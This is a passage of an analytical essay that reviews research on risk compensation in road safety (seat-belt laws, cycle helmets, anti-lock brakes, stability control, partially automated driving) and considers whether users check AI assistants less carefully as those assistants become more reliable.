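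Nearly two decades later, Anderson, Liang and Sabia (2022), in *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, reproduced the main results and added data up to 2019. Laws that let police stop unbelted drivers cut occupant deaths by 5% to 9%, and most of their analyses showed no effect on people outside cars. With the added data, the unexplained increase was no longer statistically significant. But when they gave larger states more weight, most versions showed a rise in deaths outside cars after states moved from weaker to stricter enforcement. *Risk compensation or risk reduction* (2007) found instead that people outside cars were also safer when belt use rose.

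If belted drivers gradually became more careless, as Reinhardt-Rutland predicted, the benefit of a seat belt law should shrink over time. In the later data, however, one of Anderson and colleagues' estimates was that a strict law reduced occupant deaths by about 4% in its first year and 8% after four years or more. This doesn't fully settle the matter, because belts also became normal in other states, and comparing states would not reveal carelessness that had grown across a whole generation of American drivers.

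### How large could the offset be?

The evidence against a full offset is much stronger than the evidence against a partial one. A rough calculation, not taken from any of these studies, gives an idea of how large a partial offset could still be.

On average, 31% of people in the front seats wore belts just before their state passed a seat belt law, and Cohen and Einav estimate that a strictly enforced law raised belt use by 22 percentage points. If a belt prevents 45% of deaths in crashes, and the new wearers were as likely to crash as anyone else, occupant deaths should have fallen by about 11%. They actually fell by 5% to 9%, so between a fifth and a half of the expected benefit did not occur.

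If compensation explained all of the gap, crashes would have had to rise by 3% to 7%. The data on deaths among people outside cars are too imprecise to rule out such a rise. For the same increase in belt use, the 95% confidence interval around Cohen and Einav's estimate runs from a 14% fall in those deaths to an 11% rise. Their finding of no significant effect is therefore consistent with modest compensation or none.

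It doesn't allow for a large enough rise in deaths outside cars to cancel the lives saved. About 35,000 car occupants and 5,000 people outside cars died each year in this period. A 5% fall in occupant deaths saves at least 1,750 lives, so deaths outside cars would have to rise by about 35% to offset it.

Another good explanation for the gap, which traffic researchers call selective recruitment, involves no change in driving. The people who start wearing belts because of a law are the more careful drivers, who seldom crash, so protecting them saves fewer lives than the average suggests. *Seat Belt Usage and Risk Taking in Driving Behavior* (1980) found that unbelted drivers on a Detroit freeway followed other cars more closely than belted ones did. Janssen designed the Dutch study to distinguish selective recruitment from compensation, and both may contribute to the gap.

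Defenders of risk compensation reasonably object that average estimates include people whose belt use didn't change. Someone who already wore a belt has no reason to drive differently after a law, and neither does someone who ignores it. *Methodological issues in testing the hypothesis of risk compensation* argues that including such people pushes estimates towards zero. New wearers could therefore be compensating more than the average suggests. But this doesn't change the number of pedestrians who die, which is what matters in deciding whether a law does more harm than good.

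Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006) also note that most earlier tests had found some offsetting behaviour, though mostly using national or state totals. These findings are some evidence for a partial offset, but many of the tests had the problems that Cohen and Einav set out to correct.

### Can people have a target level of risk?

Wilde's theory requires drivers to offset safety improvements fully. In 1986 Evans tested it against seven kinds of data, including accident rates on different types of road and changes in accidents over time. He found that the data did not fit the idea that drivers return to a fixed level of risk. For example, rural interstate highways had 19.1 deaths per billion hours of driving in 1972. By 1974, after fuel shortages and a new 55 mph speed limit, the rate had fallen to 10.3. If the theory were right, the rate would have climbed back to its 1972 level as drivers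 noticed that the roads had become safer, but it did not.

Some researchers tried to save the theory by speaking of "partial homeostasis". Evans compared this to a "partial conservation of mass", in which half of the material always disappears. He accepted that people change their behaviour when conditions change, but rejected the claim that they change it by exactly enough to keep the risk the same.

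Wilde replied mainly by attacking Evans's statistics. He argued that old accident records were open to too many interpretations, and that well-controlled field experiments would be a better test. A defender of homeostasis could also argue that fuel shortages and a lower speed limit might have lowered the target level of risk by making fast driving more expensive. But if any lasting fall in deaths can count as a fall in the target, accident records can't show that the theory is wrong. To test it, researchers need to measure the target separately, or study a safety measure that doesn't change the target.

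Seat belts protect people in crashes without making speeding more expensive, so they should do little to change how much risk people accept. Risk homeostasis theory predicts that such a measure won't reduce deaths for long. But occupant deaths fell and stayed lower after belt laws, which is a serious problem for the theory. It could explain the lasting fall only if the laws also made people want to be safer, perhaps through the publicity that came with them.

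Something close to a full offset may happen when people have a strong reason to use all the safety they can get. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* examined Formula One racing and estimated that safety changes from 1963 to 1973 left the number of driver casualties unchanged on average. A racing driver wins by going faster, so any added protection is worth converting into speed. Someone driving to work gains a minute or two, and a belt does nothing to help the car corner or stop. (Anti-lock brakes do change how a car handles, so drivers may respond to them differently.)

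### Cyclists and the drivers who pass them

A cyclist might ride less carefully in a helmet, or drivers might take less care around a cyclist who is wearing one. The best-known study is about drivers' behaviour.

For *Drivers overtaking bicyclists* (2007), Walker rode 320 km around Salisbury and Bristol with a hidden sensor that measured how close vehicles came. He wore a helmet for part of the time. The 2,355 vehicles he recorded overtaking him passed about 8.5 cm closer when he had the helmet on. In an earlier survey, drivers said they thought cyclists with helmets were more sensible and predictable, which may be why the drivers who overtook Walker left less room when he wore one.

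Olivier and Walter (2013), in *Bicycle Helmet Wearing Is Not Associated with Close Motor Vehicle Passing*, reanalysed Walker's data. The difference in passing distance shrank to 5.8 cm once they allowed for vehicle size, city and how far Walker rode from the kerb. Vehicles came within a metre, a common safety limit, in 5.2% of passes with the helmet and 4.1% without, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Olivier and Walter concluded that the helmet affected passing distance only when drivers were already leaving plenty of room.

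They also argued that Walker's result was spuriously significant because the sample was too large. This objection is weak because a large sample makes it easier to detect small differences that are real. A better question is whether 5.8 cm matters to a cyclist's safety.

Walker and Robinson (2019), in *Bicycle helmet wearing is associated with closer overtaking by drivers*, replied that dividing passes into "close" and "not close" discards most of the information, and that a slightly different limit would have reversed the conclusion. Olivier and Walter's figures support part of this, since the effect was significant with a limit of 1.5 metres. At one metre, their results are consistent with the odds of a close pass being anywhere from somewhat lower to about two thirds higher with a helmet. Only 13 vehicles came within 75 cm, far too few to show whether helmets affect the most dangerous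 passes.

The data therefore show that drivers passed this rider slightly closer when he wore a helmet, but not that they were more likely to hit him. Walker also knew when he was wearing it, and could have unintentionally ridden a little differently. Later research hasn't resolved the question. For *Influences on lateral passing distance when motor vehicles overtake bicycles*, Rubie, Haworth and colleagues (2020) found 36 independent studies of passing distance, but they could combine results for only four factors, which did not include helmets.

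In an experiment published in 2016, Gamble and Walker asked 80 adults to wear either a bicycle helmet or a baseball cap, supposedly to hold an eye tracker in place, while playing a computer game. Players earned more by inflating a balloon further, but lost their winnings if it burst. People in helmets took more risks than those in caps. This can't be the compensation Peltzman described, because a helmet doesn't protect anyone from a balloon bursting on a screen. If the effect is real, wearing safety equipment makes people bolder in general. That is a much stranger claim than Peltzman's, and it needs more evidence than one small experiment.

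By then, injury researchers had long been impatient with claims like these. Thompson (2002) titled an article *Risk compensation theory should be subject to systematic reviews*. Esmaeilikia and colleagues published such a review for bicycle helmets in 2019. Of the 23 studies they found, 18 did not support the idea that helmets lead to riskier behaviour, three gave mixed results, and two supported it. In many of the studies, people with helmets behaved more safely.

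Careful people may be more likely to wear a helmet, just as careful drivers were more likely to wear belts, so that last finding doesn't show that helmets make people careful. Experiments that compare the same riders with and without a helmet avoid this problem. In one, regular wearers were more cautious without a helmet and rode more slowly, while people who seldom wore one rode at about the same speed either way.

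## Did anti-lock brakes and stability control change how people drive?

Unlike seat belts, anti-lock brakes and stability control change how the car handles, so a driver who has them could corner faster or follow other cars more closely and perhaps still avoid a crash. If safety equipment leads people to take more risks when they drive, it should happen with these systems.

In an emergency, many drivers brake so hard that the wheels lock and slide. A car with locked front wheels keeps going straight however the driver steers, and a car with locked rear wheels can spin. Anti-lock brakes (ABS) detect when a wheel is about to lock, then release and reapply its brake many times a second, so the driver can steer while braking hard. When ABS activates, it makes a noise and the pedal shudders, so drivers can learn what it feels like and roughly what it does.

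Stability control compares where the driver is steering with where the car is going. If the car starts to slide, the system brakes individual wheels or cuts engine power to bring it back on course. Kahane and Dang (2009), in *The Long-Term Effect of ABS in Passenger Cars and LTVs*, point out that stability control can act before the driver is aware of any danger, whereas ABS can't act until the driver brakes.

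ABS did well on the test track. Between 1988 and 1991 the US road-safety agency, NHTSA, tested it in straight-line emergency stops, using expert drivers who knew they would have to brake hard. The car never swung sideways in 494 stops with ABS on, but it did in 72 of 88 stops on a slippery sealant with ABS off. ABS shortened stopping distances by 14% on wet asphalt or concrete and 5% on dry concrete, but lengthened them by 28% on gravel.

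### The Munich taxis

The best-known experiment on ABS took place in Munich in the 1980s, when few cars had it. As *Improved safety through improved technical measures* explains, Aschenbrenner and Biehl wanted to test Wilde's theory, under which less cautious driving should cancel the benefits of ABS. They randomly assigned taxi drivers to cars with or without ABS, collected accident data for 1981 to 1983, and studied driving behaviour and attitudes in 1985 and 1986.

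Vrolix (2006) summarises the results in *Behavioural Adaptation, Risk Compensation, Risk Homeostasis and Moral Hazard in Traffic Safety*. The taxis were identical apart from their brakes. Drivers with ABS drove faster, turned more sharply, kept to their lane less accurately and braked very hard more often. They also got into more situations where someone had to act quickly to avoid a collision. According to Damn Interesting's *The Balance of Risk* (2006), the observers did not know which taxis had ABS, so their expectations can't have biased what they recorded.

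Popular accounts, including that one, add that the ABS taxis had more accidents, but the difference was small enough to be chance. The researchers later analysed another year of the company's accidents and found no difference in number or severity between taxis with and without ABS, although the ABS taxis had more accidents on slippery roads, where the brakes should have helped most.

The experiment is good evidence that these drivers changed how they drove, because random assignment kept bolder drivers from choosing the cars with ABS. It is much weaker evidence that the change cancelled the whole benefit of ABS. Kahane and Dang estimate that ABS reduced crashes of all kinds in the United States by about 6%. Detecting a difference that small would take several thousand accidents, and one taxi company is unlikely to have had that many in a few years.

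Taxi drivers are also unusual. They drive all day, so they have many chances to learn what their brakes can do, and they have a reason to hurry. The researchers identified six ways drivers compensated, including overestimating how much safety ABS provides in certain conditions and driving inattentively because they felt safer. Inattention is closer to the worry about AI assistants than fast driving is.

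### Do ordinary drivers respond?

A closed-track experiment in Canada suggests that practice with ABS affects how fast people drive. Smiley and Rochford told 40 drivers about the benefits of ABS and gave half of them 30 minutes of emergency braking practice, according to *NHTSA Light Vehicle Antilock Brake System Research Program Task 7.1* (Mazzae, Garrott and colleagues, 2001). Another 40 drove with standard brakes, half of them after practice. Drivers who had practised with ABS went faster than those with standard brakes. Drivers who had only heard about ABS did not go significantly faster, though both ABS groups pressed the brake pedal harder.

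People may drive differently on a test track, where there is no traffic and someone has just demonstrated the brakes. For *An investigation of behavioural adaptation to airbags and antilock brakes* (1997), Sagberg and colleagues filmed taxis on the way to Oslo airport. Taxis with ABS followed the vehicle in front by an average of 2.2 seconds, compared with 2.8 seconds for taxis without it.

At 80 km/h, that difference is about 13 metres. A car braking hard from that speed needs very roughly 35 metres to stop on a dry road and 50 on a wet one. Based on NHTSA's test results, ABS would shorten those distances by about 2 metres and 7 metres. If ABS was the reason these drivers followed more closely, they reduced their following distance by more than ABS reduced their stopping distance. But the researchers observed the taxis in ordinary traffic instead of assigning them at random, so other differences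 between the drivers could account for some of the gap.

Mazzae and colleagues looked for a similar effect among ordinary motorists. They measured the speeds of 7,464 vehicles from bridges over four Ohio highways, then used the number plates to find out which had ABS. Vehicles with ABS averaged 69.9 mph and those without averaged 69.5 mph. The difference was not statistically significant once the researchers adjusted for vehicle age, site and whether the road was wet. It was also not noticeably larger on wet roads, where ABS has the most effect.

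The study by Mazzae and colleagues makes it unlikely that ordinary drivers with ABS go much faster on the highway. It does not support their broader conclusion that drivers don't adapt to ABS in real traffic. They measured only speed, in daylight and mostly on straight roads, so they could not have detected closer following or faster cornering. A small group of reckless drivers would also barely change the average speed.

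A telephone survey by the same agency suggests why drivers might not change how they drive. Most had heard of ABS, but many did not know what it did, and 18% did not know whether their own car had it. Drivers who don't know their car has ABS, and have never felt it work, have no reason to drive differently. Some owners were overconfident, though, and thought, for example, that ABS let them follow other cars more closely.

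### Fewer collisions, more cars off the road

Once ABS was common, researchers studying crashes in several countries found that cars with ABS hit other vehicles less often but ran off the road more often.

*Effectiveness of ABS and Vehicle Stability Control Systems* (Burton, Delaney et al., 2004), a widely quoted Australian analysis, compared crashes that injured the driver in cars of the same models with and without ABS. It used side impacts, which ABS should hardly affect, to estimate how many cars of each kind were on the road. Cars with ABS had 35% more run-off-road crashes (95% confidence interval 14% to 61%). They had 18% fewer collisions with other vehicles in Victoria and Queensland, but this result met only a looser standard of significance, and in New South Wales the reduction was a negligible 4%. ABS was optional on these models, so the people who paid for it may already have driven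 differently.

Kahane and Dang had far more data, covering US crashes from 1995 to 2007. The table shows their estimates of how ABS changed the number of passenger cars involved in crashes. "Slippery" means wet, snowy or icy.

| Type of crash | Fatal, all roads | Fatal, slippery roads | All severities, all roads | All severities, slippery roads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All crashes | −1% | +1% | −6% | −16% |
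| Running off the road | +9% | +34% | +1% | +13% |
| Hitting another vehicle, driver at fault | −4% | −12% | −17% | −37% |
| Hitting a pedestrian, cyclist or animal | −13% | no change | +8% | +8% |

The increases in fatal run-off-road crashes are statistically significant, but the overall changes in fatal crashes are indistinguishable from zero. ABS therefore prevented many ordinary collisions without reducing fatal ones, and it would look like a clear success if every crash were counted equally. It was still worth having, since Kahane and Dang estimate that the less serious crashes it prevents would otherwise cost the United States about $9 billion a year.

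### Why did more cars leave the road?

If riskier driving were the main cause, drivers with ABS should harm other people more, as Peltzman predicted for drivers with seat belts. The evidence mostly suggests otherwise. Farmer, Lund and colleagues, in *Fatal crashes of passenger vehicles before and after adding antilock braking systems*, found that cars with ABS had more crashes that killed their own occupants and somewhat fewer that killed people in other vehicles. Better brakes could be hiding some extra recklessness, though. Evans and Gerrish found that on dry roads, where ABS does little to shorten stops, cars with it were 23% (±15 percentage points) more likely to hit a moving car in front. Their drivers may have been following more closely, although on wet roads the same cars were 32% less likely to hit the car ahead.

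The increase in fatal run-off-road crashes with ABS also shrank over time, although under this explanation it should have grown as drivers got to know ABS and took more advantage of it. NHTSA's data showed 28% more of these crashes with ABS from 1989 to 1993, compared with 9% more in the later period. Harless and Hoffer found that the early increase was almost entirely among drivers who had been drinking. From 1993 to 1995, these drivers had 64% more fatal crashes with ABS than expected, while sober drivers had 11% fewer. In the next three years, the increase among drinking drivers disappeared.

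Misuse of the brakes fits that timing better. Drivers accustomed to older brakes had learned to pump the pedal on slippery roads, which defeats ABS, and some took their foot off when they felt the pedal shudder. In 1995 the agency and the car industry began a campaign telling drivers to "stomp, stay, and steer". Some drivers may also have failed to brake hard enough. TRL, a British transport research organisation, found more accidents among women and older men who drove cars with ABS, even when they knew about the system, and suggested that younger men might be better able to press the pedal with the necessary force.

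But drivers who let go of the brake should hit the car in front more often, and those collisions became rarer. Misuse also can't easily explain why run-off-road crashes were still more common in newer cars long after the campaign.

The third explanation is that ABS lets panicking drivers steer. A driver without ABS who brakes hard and wrenches the wheel slides straight ahead, perhaps into the car in front. ABS lets the car turn, so it misses the other car but may end up in a ditch. This would explain why collisions with other cars fell while crashes off the road rose, even if no one had been driving less carefully.

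It also fits the 30% rise in fatal crashes in which a car hit a fixed object with its side, and the 85% rise in such crashes on slippery roads. A car that hits a tree sideways has usually been sliding. On a wet road, hard braking uses up much of the tyres' grip, so even moderate steering can start a slide that ABS can't stop.

Researchers mostly failed to reproduce this. In one NHTSA experiment, they suddenly moved a polystyrene car into the path of drivers who thought they were in a study of normal driving. The drivers steered sharply, but few left the road. On dry pavement, 69% did not brake hard enough to trigger ABS or lock the wheels. Burton and colleagues suspect that the emergency was too mild to provoke the kind of swerve that kills people.

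Kahane and Dang say they still have no convincing explanation for the increase in run-off-road crashes. Panic steering fits the pattern of crashes best, and misuse probably made the early years worse. Riskier driving may have contributed, particularly among drivers like the Munich taxi drivers, but the increase alone isn't evidence of it.

### The effect of stability control

The results for stability control were much better. In 2007 NHTSA estimated that it had reduced fatal run-off-road crashes by 36% in passenger cars and 70% in light trucks and vans, and fatal crashes of all kinds by 14% and 28%. NHTSA compared vehicles that had both systems with vehicles of the same models that had only ABS. The data came from the early years of stability control, so they could not show whether its benefits would fade as drivers got used to it.

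Stability control reduced fatal run-off-road crashes in passenger cars by far more than ABS had increased them. A 9% increase followed by a 36% reduction leaves 1.09 × 0.64, or about 0.70, of the original number, a net fall of about 30%.

Crash statistics include the effect of any change in how people drove, so they rule out a full offset in this period but not a partial one. If drivers had relied on stability control and driven in a way that would have caused 10% more of these crashes without the device, it would have had to prevent about 42% of them to produce the 36% reduction that NHTSA found. The statistics would look the same if drivers had not changed and the device had prevented 36%.

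### Do drivers respond only to what they notice?

People may compensate for ABS because they can feel it, and not for stability control because they can't. Damn Interesting makes a similar point about windscreen safety glass, which drivers don't notice and which doesn't change how most of them drive.

Comparing ABS with stability control doesn't support that conclusion very well, because the devices differ in more important ways. ABS works properly only if the driver keeps pressing the pedal and steers sensibly, whereas stability control needs no particular response. Stability control also counteracts the sideways slide that sends cars off the road, which ABS often can't do. It would therefore prevent more of these crashes even if drivers responded to both devices in the same way, or didn't respond to either.

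ABS is not very noticeable because it rarely activates over the life of a car, and Kahane and Dang suggest that drivers may get too little practice to use it well. The stability-control estimates also use cars with ABS as the baseline, so any recklessness that ABS encouraged is present in both groups.

The differences between drivers with ABS are more informative. On the Canadian track, people drove faster after they had felt what the brakes could do, but not after only hearing about them. Taxi drivers in Munich and Oslo, who knew their cars well, seem to have changed how they drove, while ordinary drivers in Ohio went no faster. These results fit the idea that people compensate for safety they have experienced, but they don't prove it. Taxi drivers also have more to gain from hurrying, and the Ohio study measured only one kind of response.

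Motorcycles should provide a harder test, because a rider whose wheel locks can easily fall. ABS removes a danger that riders feel directly, so they may have more reason than car drivers to trust it. Burton and colleagues reviewed the evidence in 2004 and found suggestions that riders with ABS were overconfident, but very little crash data. *Cost-benefit analysis for ABS of motorcycles*, a German study, projected that under its more optimistic assumptions, ABS would be worthwhile in 2015 for anyone who rode more than 2,200 km a year, compared with an average of 3,900 km. The study forecasts costs and benefits, so it can't show whether riders with ABS brake later or ride faster in the rain.

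## Which road-safety findings carry over to AI assistants?

Taxi drivers in Munich drove more aggressively when their cars had anti-lock brakes, while drivers in Newfoundland who started wearing seat belts drove much as they had before. Whether either result applies to AI assistants depends on why drivers responded to the brakes but barely to the seat belts.

In a lecture published in 2000, the injury researcher James Hedlund reviewed the evidence on risk compensation. He argued that it is more likely when people notice a safety measure, are affected by it, have a reason to change their behaviour, and are free to do so.

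### Would users compensate for a better assistant?

*Societal perspectives on risk awareness and risk competence* points out that drivers notice better brakes but not shatterproof windscreens. A more reliable assistant falls somewhere in between. Users can't see a lower error rate in a single output, so they have to infer it from finding fewer errors or hear about it. Hearing about it may be enough to change how carefully they check. In the air traffic experiment by Bowden and colleagues, people's expectations affected how well they caught a failure. On the Canadian test track, however, drivers who had only heard about anti-lock brakes did not drive significantly faster.

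Users also notice some errors much more than others. *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* quotes a Tesla driver whose car braked on a clear interstate for no apparent reason, dropping from 80 mph to about 40. The driver stopped using the automation for about a month. Many people would miss a wrong figure in a spreadsheet, which is far less obvious than sudden braking. If a new version of an assistant stops writing clumsy sentences but still invents the occasional figure, its users will overestimate how much it has improved.

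The second condition holds for anyone who has to correct the assistant's mistakes, since fewer mistakes save them time. It holds less well when a client or supplier bears the consequences. A worker who never bore them has little to adjust to when mistakes become rarer, though such a worker probably wasn't checking much before.

According to Bjoernskau's *Hypotheses on risk compensation*, people need a reason to change before they adapt, but a reason alone is not enough. Bjoernskau therefore also asks what opportunities drivers have to act on it. Users of AI assistants have an unusually strong reason. A commuter gains little by speeding, but the analyst in Lijo's example saved nearly half an hour by skipping the check. Someone with a daily quota of drafts to approve is, in this respect, more like a taxi driver than a commuter.

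Users of AI assistants also have a lot of freedom to take less care. Other traffic, speed limits and the police restrict what a driver can do with extra safety, whereas a person reviewing a draft alone can approve it with one click without reading it. An employer can restrict that freedom, for instance by having a second person recalculate the figures. But when agents produce more text than anyone could read, as in Anthropic's engineering department, people have to leave most of it unread, so they aren't choosing to use up a safety margin.

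A better assistant therefore meets Hedlund's conditions more fully than a seat belt does, and it would be surprising if users didn't respond to it at all. The conditions don't indicate how large the response will be. Face masks are visible to everyone, and people can respond to them simply by standing nearer to each other. *People interact closer when a face mask is worn* found that people did so, but concluded that the compensation was at best partial.

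### A belt still works after the mistake

A seat belt limits the harm after a mistake but does none of the driving or watching for the driver. A reliable assistant does the task itself, so the user's only remaining job is to watch for its mistakes.

So a careless driver keeps the benefit of the belt, which still holds in the crash that the carelessness caused. A reliable assistant gives no protection against an error it has already made. At that point only the user's checking stands between the error and its consequences, and the checking is what may have declined. (The closest thing to a seat belt in office work is an undo button, or a bank that can recall a payment.)

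Drivers also get constant feedback on their attention. If they look away for a few seconds, the car drifts and they have to correct it. Someone who stops paying attention to a good assistant usually sees nothing go wrong.

The offset is calculated similarly in both cases, but its size probably differs. Drivers would have to crash nearly twice as often to cancel the protection of a seat belt, and ordinary motorists have never come close to that. In monitoring tasks, however, the share of failures that people miss can differ several-fold without anyone acting recklessly. In the 1993 gauge experiment, people missed nearly four times as large a share when the automation's reliability was constant as when it varied. The small offset with seat belts is therefore poor evidence that the offset with assistants will be small.

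However, improvements to an assistant can reduce errors by much more than a seat belt reduces harm. If the error rate fell tenfold and the share of errors that users miss rose fourfold, users would still miss fewer errors in total.

### Choosing to check less, and failing to notice

Risk compensation is a choice to trade a safety margin for something else, such as speed or free time, whereas vigilance can lapse even in someone who is trying to be careful. Both occur among people who supervise automated cars. According to *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, these drivers lose track of the road when they turn to other tasks, such as using the entertainment system, and when their minds wander during a monotonous drive.

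In 2018 an Uber test car struck and killed a pedestrian in the Phoenix area. According to *Preface to the Special Issue*, an overview of driver monitoring, the backup driver was watching television on a phone. That driver chose to do something else, but a driver who stares at an empty road for an hour and then reacts too late may not have chosen to stop paying attention. Telling that person to take the job seriously would achieve little.

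Raising the stakes is one way to tell whether users are choosing to check less or are trying to catch errors and failing. Suppose clerks with a 90% reliable assistant catch 95% of planted errors, and clerks with a 99% reliable one catch 60%. An experimenter then truthfully tells both groups that the bank can't recover any payment in the next batch, and offers a large bonus for every error found. If the clerks with the better assistant now catch 95%, they had been choosing to check less. If they open every invoice and take twice as long but still catch only 60%, they are trying and failing. The experimenter has to record how much the clerks check as well as how much they catch, because the initial 60% catch rate fits either explanation.

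Other signs can help distinguish compensation from a lapse. People who compensate should gain something by checking less, usually time, and should cut back most where an error would harm them least. They should start soon after they come to believe that the assistant has improved. A lapse brings no such gain and should get worse the longer someone works on the task. The resulting error should surprise someone who thought they were checking properly.

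Kunar and colleagues reduced misses in mammogram searches by explaining why cancers matter, which suggests that people have some control over how much they miss. But choices and lapses also reinforce each other. For example, a clerk who decides to answer emails while approving payments will probably miss more problems in the invoices they do open.

### When the car steers and the driver watches

Partly automated driving is the closest parallel in road safety to supervising an AI agent. The car controls its speed, following distance and lane position, while the driver has to keep watching and take over when the car can't handle a situation.

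Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018), in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, tested how well people do this when the automation is very good. The participants were 106 Volvo employees who did not work on automated driving. Each sat in a car that followed another car around a Swedish test track. After half an hour, the car in front swerved and revealed an obstacle about three seconds ahead, either an inflatable dummy car or a full rubbish bag.

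The first 30 drivers received only brief instructions to supervise the car, and no reminders. More than a third of them looked away from the road for over eight seconds at least once, and one looked away for nearly forty. Another was asleep when the obstacle appeared after half an hour of driving, with two researchers in the car. In this experiment the car braked by itself, and only one person had started to steer before it braked.

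For the other 76 drivers, the car did not brake. They got a warning whenever they looked away for too long, and fuller instructions about their responsibilities. About a week beforehand, 60 of them had also attended a class on the car's limitations, including the kinds of object it would not avoid. The warnings kept the drivers' eyes on the road, but 21 of the 76 still drove into an obstacle they were looking at.

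In *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021) re-examined the recordings to find out why. Requiring drivers to keep hold of the steering wheel did not reduce crashes. Of the 30 drivers who had to hold it, 9 crashed, compared with 7 of the 30 who had the same training but could let go. Afterwards, 95% of those who crashed said they had expected the car to act, although the researchers had told them it might not.

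All 21 drivers who crashed were among the 46 who reported high trust in the car's ability to handle the obstacle. None of the 26 who reported low trust crashed. High-trust drivers also started to steer about 0.8 seconds later, in which time a car at 70 km/h travels about 16 metres. But the drivers rated their trust only after the event, so crashing may have affected their answers, and Pipkorn and colleagues therefore treat the link as an association.

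These crashes don't fit either of the explanations above very well. Most of the drivers weren't gaining anything by waiting, and they were looking straight at the obstacle. They saw the bag but didn't realise that the car was about to hit it. A reader of an AI summary could do the same by noticing an odd figure and assuming that the assistant must have found it in the source. (Choice did play some part. Of the five who crashed in the smaller of these two experiments, two said they had decided not to intervene, and some answers pointed out that hitting the object in a controlled test was probably not dangerous.)

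In the smaller experiment, an early failure evidently didn't prepare every driver for a different kind of failure later. Halfway through the drive, the car drifted into the next lane, and 6 of the 16 drivers did nothing about it. Fifteen minutes later, 5 of the 16 hit the bag. There was no comparison group without the drift, so we can't tell whether it helped some of the drivers.

Victor and colleagues had no comparison group driving a less reliable car or an ordinary one. The 28% crash rate therefore shows that attentive people can fail to step in, but not how much the car's reliability contributed. Volvo employees may also trust a Volvo more than other people would.

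The time pressure is specific to driving. Some of the drivers realised what was happening but had too little time to respond, whereas someone reading a draft contract can stop and think. But that reader could easily share the drivers' expectation that the machine will deal with the problem, and might never be forced to reconsider it.

### A month behind the wheel

Half an hour on a test track gives drivers little time to get used to a system. PropertyCasualty360's *Partial automation causes drivers to let focus slip* (2020) describes a month-long study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded US research organisation, and MIT's AgeLab. Ten people drove a Land Rover that controlled its speed and following distance, and ten drove a Volvo that could also keep itself in its lane.

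At first, drivers showed signs of disengagement about as often with automation as when driving manually, according to ETSC's *US study shows drivers let their focus slip*. After a month with a Volvo's lane-keeping system, they were more than twice as likely to show such signs as at the beginning. They were also more than 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as when driving manually, according to IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation*.

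The researchers then used the same method with three groups of Volvo drivers, 29 people in all, in *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers*. The groups used the system somewhat differently, possibly because its software had changed. Ian Reagan, who led the first study, says in IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* that the system "was linked to more distraction for all three".

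The month-long trials suggest that a single laboratory session can miss much of the change in people's behaviour. They also show that high stakes alone don't keep people attentive, since these drivers were risking their own lives. But the groups were very small, and the trials measured drivers' eye and hand behaviour rather than missed hazards. A driver who glances at a phone on an empty motorway may still look up in time. The trials also compared automation with ordinary driving, so they don't show what would happen if a good system became better.

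The design of a system may affect how its owners behave. In an IIHS survey, owners of cars with Tesla's Autopilot or General Motors' Super Cruise were more likely than owners of cars with Nissan's ProPILOT Assist to do things that took their hands off the wheel or their eyes off the road. One difference is that ProPILOT's lane-keeping stays on when drivers adjust the steering, according to IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving*. That might keep drivers involved, but those who want to do other things at the wheel may also choose cars with more permissive systems.

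### Did more cars crash?

Drivers who pay less attention could crash more. *Convenience or safety system?* (Cicchino, 2024) compared police-reported crashes in 17 US states for BMW cars and Nissan Rogues with different equipment. It found no clear evidence that partial automation either prevented or increased crashes.

In the Nissans studied, automatic emergency braking, which stops the car when the driver fails to, roughly halved rear-end crashes on motorways and similar roads. Cars that also had partial automation had 26% fewer of these crashes than cars with emergency braking alone. But they had 43% fewer on roads with limits of 35 mph or less, where people seldom use partial automation, so something else about the cars or their owners must explain at least part of the difference. For crashes in which a car left its lane, Cicchino suspected better headlights, because the gap was widest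 in the dark.

BMWs with partial automation had 11% fewer lane-departure crashes than those with only a system that corrects drifting, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 32% fewer to 17% more. Drivers use partial automation only part of the time, so even a large effect on risk while it is on would change total crashes much less. In a trial of Volvo's system that Cicchino cites, average use was between 8% and 20% of motorway miles. If BMW drivers used theirs for 10%, doubling their risk while it was on would raise total lane-departure crashes on these roads by 10%, and halving their risk would lower the total by 5%. The study could not have distinguished either change from no effect.

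In Cicchino's comparison, crashes fall sharply with emergency braking, where the person drives and the machine monitors for mistakes, but a further benefit is hard to find with partial automation, where the machine drives and the person monitors. This isn't a clean test of the two arrangements, because emergency braking had already prevented many of the crashes that partial automation might have. But de Winter and colleagues at Delft also argue that people are probably inadequate supervisors of today's driving automation. They have tested designs in which the person stays the main driver and the computer takes over only if an eye tracker shows that the person is distracted. The office equivalent is an assistant that checks a person's draft, which keeps the writer involved but gives up most of the time the assistant would have saved by writing it.

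Another option is to have no supervisor. Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, according to IIHS. Supervision is most likely to fail when a machine is reliable enough that people stop watching it but still makes too many mistakes to be left alone.

### What crash investigations add

When NHTSA closed its main investigation of Autopilot in April 2024, it concluded that weak checks on drivers' attention had led to foreseeable misuse and avoidable crashes. *Tesla crash under investigation in US* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the agency has opened nearly 50 special investigations of Tesla crashes involving driver assistance since 2016. Investigators can show that a particular driver failed to step in but, as with aviation incidents, they can't calculate how often drivers catch the system's failures.

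First reports can also suggest the wrong cause. One of those investigations concerns a Tesla that hit a house in Katy, Texas, in June 2026 and killed a 76-year-old woman. Early accounts said the driver had been using driver assistance, which suggested that he or she had failed to supervise it. Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* reports that crash investigators later found the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down and overridden Autopilot.

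Concern about misuse of driver-assistance systems has continued to grow. Claims Journal's *Misuse of Driver-Assistance Systems Biggest Risk to Road Safety, Survey Finds* (2026) describes a survey of transport specialists, who considered misuse and distracting features in cars a bigger danger than mechanical faults. Two months later, a member of Congress urged NHTSA to act on misuse of Tesla's systems, including by drivers who fall asleep (Claims Journal, *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers*, 2026). Neither the survey nor the appeal measures how often drivers miss a failure, or whether they miss more as the systems improve.

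### What carries over

Seat-belt laws, stability control and automatic emergency braking saved lives or prevented crashes despite any change in how people drove. So a finding that users check a better assistant less does not show that they are worse off with it.

| Finding from the roads | Does it apply to AI assistants? | Why |
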